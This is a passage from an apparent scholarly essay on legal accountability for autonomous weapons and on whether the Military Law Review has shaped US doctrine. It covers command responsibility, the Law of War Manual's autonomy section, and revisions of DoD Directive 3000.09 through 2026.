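State responsibility does not require a guilty individual. Mako thinks a weapon's unpredictable acts are difficult to attribute to a state. *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* (2022) takes the better view that the state remains responsible through the commander who authorizes the weapon's use. For future systems that could rewrite their own rules, the article suggests treating the machine much like an organ of the state. In the ambulance case, attribution should be easy because an Army officer launched an Army weapon. Proving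 a breach would be harder. The government may say that the attack was an honest and reasonable mistake about the target, and the families would have to show, for instance, that the Army failed to take feasible precautions when it chose this weapon for this town. Such a failure is not in itself an international crime, but it can make the state responsible.

Administrative discipline has the lowest threshold. The Army can reprimand the captain or remove them from command without proving a crime. In 2016 the US military disciplined sixteen people over an attack on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, by a gunship whose human crew had mistaken the building for another target. None faced criminal charges. Such discipline can end a career, but many people would not consider it justice for the people killed.

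### The dispute over an accountability gap

Human Rights Watch concluded in a 2015 report that there was no plausible way to resolve the accountability problem, and renewed its call for a ban, according to the Future of Life Institute. The ambulance example supports the narrower claim that probably no individual is criminally liable when a well-tested weapon fails for the first time in a way nobody foresaw, though the state may be. Someone who ignored a known defect can be prosecuted.

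Those who think existing law is enough focus on the decision to launch. Filler writes that the law requires commanders to reasonably foresee the effects of using a weapon, not that the weapon itself have intentions. A commander who cannot reliably predict what a system will do in a given place should not use it there. This is a sound rule of conduct, but breaking it is not always a crime, and often would not be one under the International Criminal Court's standard of virtual certainty. In the Lieber Institute post, Mako writes that command responsibility fails when applied to autonomous weapons, but then recommends it as a key mechanism against commanders who should have known that a system was defective. That would really be direct liability for careless use, and some courts would need a lower standard of fault to impose it.

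Heller (2023), in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, replies instead that human soldiers leave the same gap in responsibility. A normally reliable cruise missile may malfunction and kill civilians, or a soldier may attack a vehicle honestly believing it is an enemy tank, and no one has committed a war crime in either case. Heller argues that the gap counts against autonomous weapons only if it is larger than the one armies already accept.

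Bo agrees that the existing gap is real but not that it is inevitable. She also doubts that anyone can make the comparison, because there are too few statistics on human targeting errors and because people and machines increasingly make their mistakes together. She cites a report that Israeli personnel sometimes authorized a bombing after spending about twenty seconds on a target marked by an AI system called Lavender. If such a strike were wrong, it would be hard to say whether the error was the machine's or the officer's. Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, answers that psychologists have studied how people decide under stress and that armies have extensive data on how accurately soldiers shoot. He puts the burden of proof on the state that wants to use the weapon.

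Even with good data, the two sides could disagree about how to measure the responsibility gap. Suppose that soldiers in a campaign would wrongly destroy ten ambulances, three of them through criminal recklessness, while autonomous weapons would destroy four, all through unforeseeable faults. With the weapons, the number of attacks with nobody to prosecute falls from seven to four, but the share with somebody to prosecute also falls, from 30 percent to zero. Sparing six ambulances is a powerful argument for the weapons. But an army whose members never risk prosecution has less reason to reduce the remaining four, unless compensation claims and discipline supply the pressure. Courts have not begun to settle this. When Bo wrote, no prosecutor had brought a war crimes case over an attack with an autonomous weapon or an AI targeting system.

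## Has the journal influenced US military legal doctrine?

The *Military Law Review* has probably had little influence on US doctrine about autonomous weapons. The Defense Department wrote its main rules on human judgment and legal review in November 2012, a year before Hauptman's article and eight years before Vazquez's, and has largely kept them. Parks's 1973 article on command responsibility has probably had much more influence, though mostly on international law.

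The journal's influence can appear in a judgment or manual that cites it, in a rule that adopts an article's proposal, or in what officers learn at the school and later apply in their jobs.

### Parks and the international tribunals

Victor Hansen, a professor at New England Law Boston, writes in the Lieber Institute's *Hays Parks and the Doctrine of Command Responsibility* that virtually all later scholarship on the doctrine starts from Parks's article. He argues that nobody before Parks had set out every part of the legal standard with practical examples. He sees the article's language and structure in Additional Protocol I, in the statutes of the tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda, and in the Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court.

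Hansen's most specific example is the Čelebići case, in which the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia tried four men over the mistreatment of prisoners at a camp. The prosecution asked the judges to presume that a superior knew of crimes that were widespread, prolonged or notorious. The judges refused, but they accepted that circumstantial evidence could prove a superior's knowledge. They listed factors to consider, such as the number and type of crimes, how far away the commander was, and the tempo of operations. Many of these factors are also on Parks's list.

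The resemblance is close, but Hansen names no court that cited Parks. The Čelebići judges took their list from a 1994 report by a UN commission of experts, which may have drawn on Parks or may have found the same factors in the trials that followed the Second World War. The treaty drafters could also consult those trials directly, and they did not adopt everything in Parks's article. Parks thought that a commander who did not know of the crimes was liable only if he was wantonly negligent. The Rome Statute requires only that a military commander "should have known", which many lawyers read as a lower standard.

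The case that the journal influenced US doctrine is weaker still. The Army's 1956 field manual held commanders responsible if they knew, or should have known from reports or by other means, that their troops were committing war crimes, and failed to take reasonable steps. Parks explained and defended that rule after My Lai, seventeen years after the Army adopted it. The United States also hasn't joined either of the treaties in which Hansen sees Parks's standard.

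In an anniversary history published in 2008, Borch set out to identify articles that had "significantly impacted military jurisprudence or otherwise stood the test of time". The history therefore doesn't cover anything the journal has printed on autonomous weapons since then.

### The Law of War Manual on autonomy

An article's ideas would have the most influence if they appeared in the *Law of War Manual*, because FM 6-27, the U.S. Army's handbook on land warfare for soldiers and Marines, gives the Manual precedence wherever the two conflict.

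Section 6.5.9 of the Manual has covered autonomy since the first edition of June 2015. It states that the law of war does not specifically prohibit autonomy in weapons, and that distinction and proportionality are obligations of people. A weapon therefore need not be able to decide whether a target is a military objective or whether the expected civilian harm is excessive, as long as the person using it complies with the law.

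Hauptman, writing eighteen months earlier, wanted people to stay in the kill chain until technology could mirror human decision-making. The Manual sets no such threshold. Its drafters may have known the article, and a footnote citing it could prove that they did, but they took a different view on this point.

The Manual can change in response to criticism. Earlier editions denied that customary law required attackers to presume that a person or object was civilian, and legal scholars objected. In July 2023 the Department of Defense revised the text to describe a duty to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. It also added a section on feasible precautions to verify targets. The Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* examines the change in connection with automation. Engineers may need to program an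 autonomous weapon to hold fire when its sensors cannot tell a military truck from a civilian one, for example. The revision brought the Manual closer to its critics' position, but they had made their case in many places, so no single article can be credited with the change.

The department's legal office also publishes a list for its lawyers, *Other Official Documents Related to the Law of War*. The list includes Directive 3000.09, US working papers for the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, and law school speeches by the department's general counsels. It contains no law review articles, but because it is limited to official material, their absence is weak evidence of what the lawyers read.

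### Directive 3000.09 from 2012 to 2026

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the Department of Defense's original directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The directive aimed to reduce failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", meaning attacks on people or things that nobody meant to target. It required designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials had to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, after a preliminary legal review, and again before fielding, after a full legal review.

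The Department of Defense made minor amendments to the directive in 2017 and reissued it on 25 January 2023 as *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the directive had grown from 15 pages to 24. The new version added ethical principles, a full-page flowchart of the decisions officials must make, and a working group to oversee the process. Experts told the outlet that these additions made a vague procedure usable without imposing any major new limits on development.

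Human Rights Watch (2023) found that the revision shared many of its predecessor's shortcomings. The group asked the department to make its reviews transparent and to limit waivers, and pointed out that the directive does not apply to the Central Intelligence Agency, which has used armed drones. *Exploring the 2023 U.S. Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* notes that the revision also changed "human operator" to "operator" in the definition of an autonomous weapon. The edit probably changed little, because the directive defines an operator as a person.

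A larger revision may be coming. President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security on 5 June 2026, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required yearly reviews after that. The update was still pending in July, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. The deadline passed on 3 September, and the department does not appear to have published a new version by early December, which would leave the January 2023 text in force.

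Congress is pressing for changes too. The defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 covers notification of waivers under the directive and, according to *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, a summary in the AGORA database of AI laws, also adds provisions on legal reviews. In July 2026 the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* described a more detailed Senate bill and a House version that leaves more to the Pentagon. It attributed the senators' interest to unease about the administration's changes to military AI policy. Just Security also mentions a public dispute in February between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic over the use of the company's model in fully autonomous weapons. Political pressures like these explain the current round of revision better than legal scholarship does.

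### Comparing the directive with the articles

The 2012 directive already contained the rule on human judgment, so Hauptman's article could not have inspired it. Instead, the article took its definition of an autonomous weapon from the department.

The directive is also more permissive than Hauptman's conclusion suggests. The phrase "human in the loop" never appears in the department's policy, as CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out before the 2023 revision. Hammerton, in *LAWS Need Laws*, reads "human judgment over the use of force" as covering when and where troops deploy a weapon, but not whom it attacks. The wording is deliberately vague, and in 2016 the United States told the United Nations that the right level of judgment depends on the environment in which the weapon operates. Whether the directive satisfies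 Hauptman depends on whether a commander who chooses only when and where to launch a weapon is still part of the kill chain.

Vazquez's proposal overlaps with the directive only in the timing of legal advice, since the directive requires a legal review before formal development. But the department had required that review since 2012, and the directive still does not give lawyers a part in the design. The department can comply by having a lawyer who never meets the engineers read a file before each approval. The article also cannot have shaped the Army's current regulation on weapons reviews, which dates from 2019, a year before the article appeared.

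If the next version of the directive put a judge advocate on every design team, the change would fit Vazquez's proposal, but officials might have made it because of a failed test, advice from the department's own lawyers or pressure from Congress. Better evidence of the article's influence would be a drafter who acknowledged it, a working paper that cited it, or a rule that copied an unusual detail from it.

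### Teaching and careers

The Judge Advocate General's Legal Center and School has its own textbooks on the law of armed conflict. The preface to its *Law of Armed Conflict Deskbook* calls the book "intended as a teaching tool, not as a collection of law review articles". The deskbook has a chapter on weapons and tactics and another on war crimes and command responsibility. The *US Law of War Handbook* (2005) also covers command responsibility. Judge advocates therefore study the subject of Parks's article, but an instructor could teach it from the trials and manuals without assigning the article.

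The journal may do more to educate its authors. A captain or major who spends months on an article about autonomous weapons is likely to be the person a commander later asks about them. This influence is plausible but nearly impossible to measure, because legal advice inside the armed forces is mostly confidential.

The influence of Parks's 1973 article is hard to separate from that of Parks himself. He taught at the school, then spent more than two decades as the Army Judge Advocate General's special assistant for law of war matters, and later worked on the *Law of War Manual* in the Defense Department's general counsel's office. Those jobs gave him a direct role in shaping doctrine. The article may have helped him get them, but he would probably have had considerable influence even if few people had read it.

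### Other places to publish

Major Bryan Jack advises the headquarters of the Army's Transformation and Training Command on national security law. In the Lieber Institute's *Future of Warfare and Law Series*, he calls a recent *Review* article, "Pacing China: LAWS and Object-Based Targeting", a "very thorough digest" of how existing law and US policy govern autonomous weapons. He says the article argues that such weapons can comply with the law through sophisticated programming and feasible precautions, and that US legal reviews ensure their design does not violate the law.

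Jack objects to the article's focus on weapons that attack objects, such as tanks or radars, rather than people. The article suggests that engineers could design a weapon to attack only things that are military by nature. Jack thinks this supports the International Committee of the Red Cross, which wants to make such a limit compulsory. He would make it a setting that commanders can switch on when needed. He bases the objection partly on statements to the United Nations, in which the US has never accepted a limit on the kinds of attack these weapons may carry out. Jack used the article as a summary of the law but rejected its suggestion where he thought it weakened the official position. If other government lawyers read the *Review* this way, its articles will tend to reinforce existing doctrine.

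Jack's post appeared in *Articles of War*, the Lieber Institute's online forum at West Point. The symposium it discusses took place in May 2025, and the institute was publishing posts from it by that November. Law reviews can seldom publish that quickly, and the *Review* appears to be behind schedule. The difference in speed will matter more if the Pentagon starts to revise the directive every year. But a short post has less room to work through the trials, treaties and counterarguments, and Jack referred readers to the *Review* for the full legal analysis.

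The department's lawyers have always been able to find these arguments outside the *Review*, and other journals published them first. Military lawyers were writing about autonomy before Hauptman. Jeffrey Thurnher, an Army judge advocate, wrote about fully autonomous targeting in 2012 for *Joint Force Quarterly*, a journal for senior officers of all the services. He and Schmitt, who chaired the Naval War College's international law department, then wrote *Out of the loop*, a legal defense of autonomous weapons against the proposed ban, for a civilian law journal at Harvard. The Naval War College's own journal, *International Law Studies*, published an article on autonomous weapons by the Swiss scholar Marco Sassòli in 2014.

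The Army War College has since produced a more direct attempt to change policy. In *A Human-Centric Framework*, Deveraux (2026) argues that the directive explains how to get approval to develop an autonomous weapon but gives commanders little guidance on when to use one. The monograph recommends certified training for people who plan attacks with these weapons, a checklist of restrictions for each mission, and a mishap reporting system like the one the military uses for aviation safety. The monograph was peer-reviewed and appeared five months before the White House ordered the update. If the next directive contains rules on using these weapons, Deveraux will have a better claim to have influenced it than Hauptman or Vazquez, but proving that influence would take the same kind of evidence.
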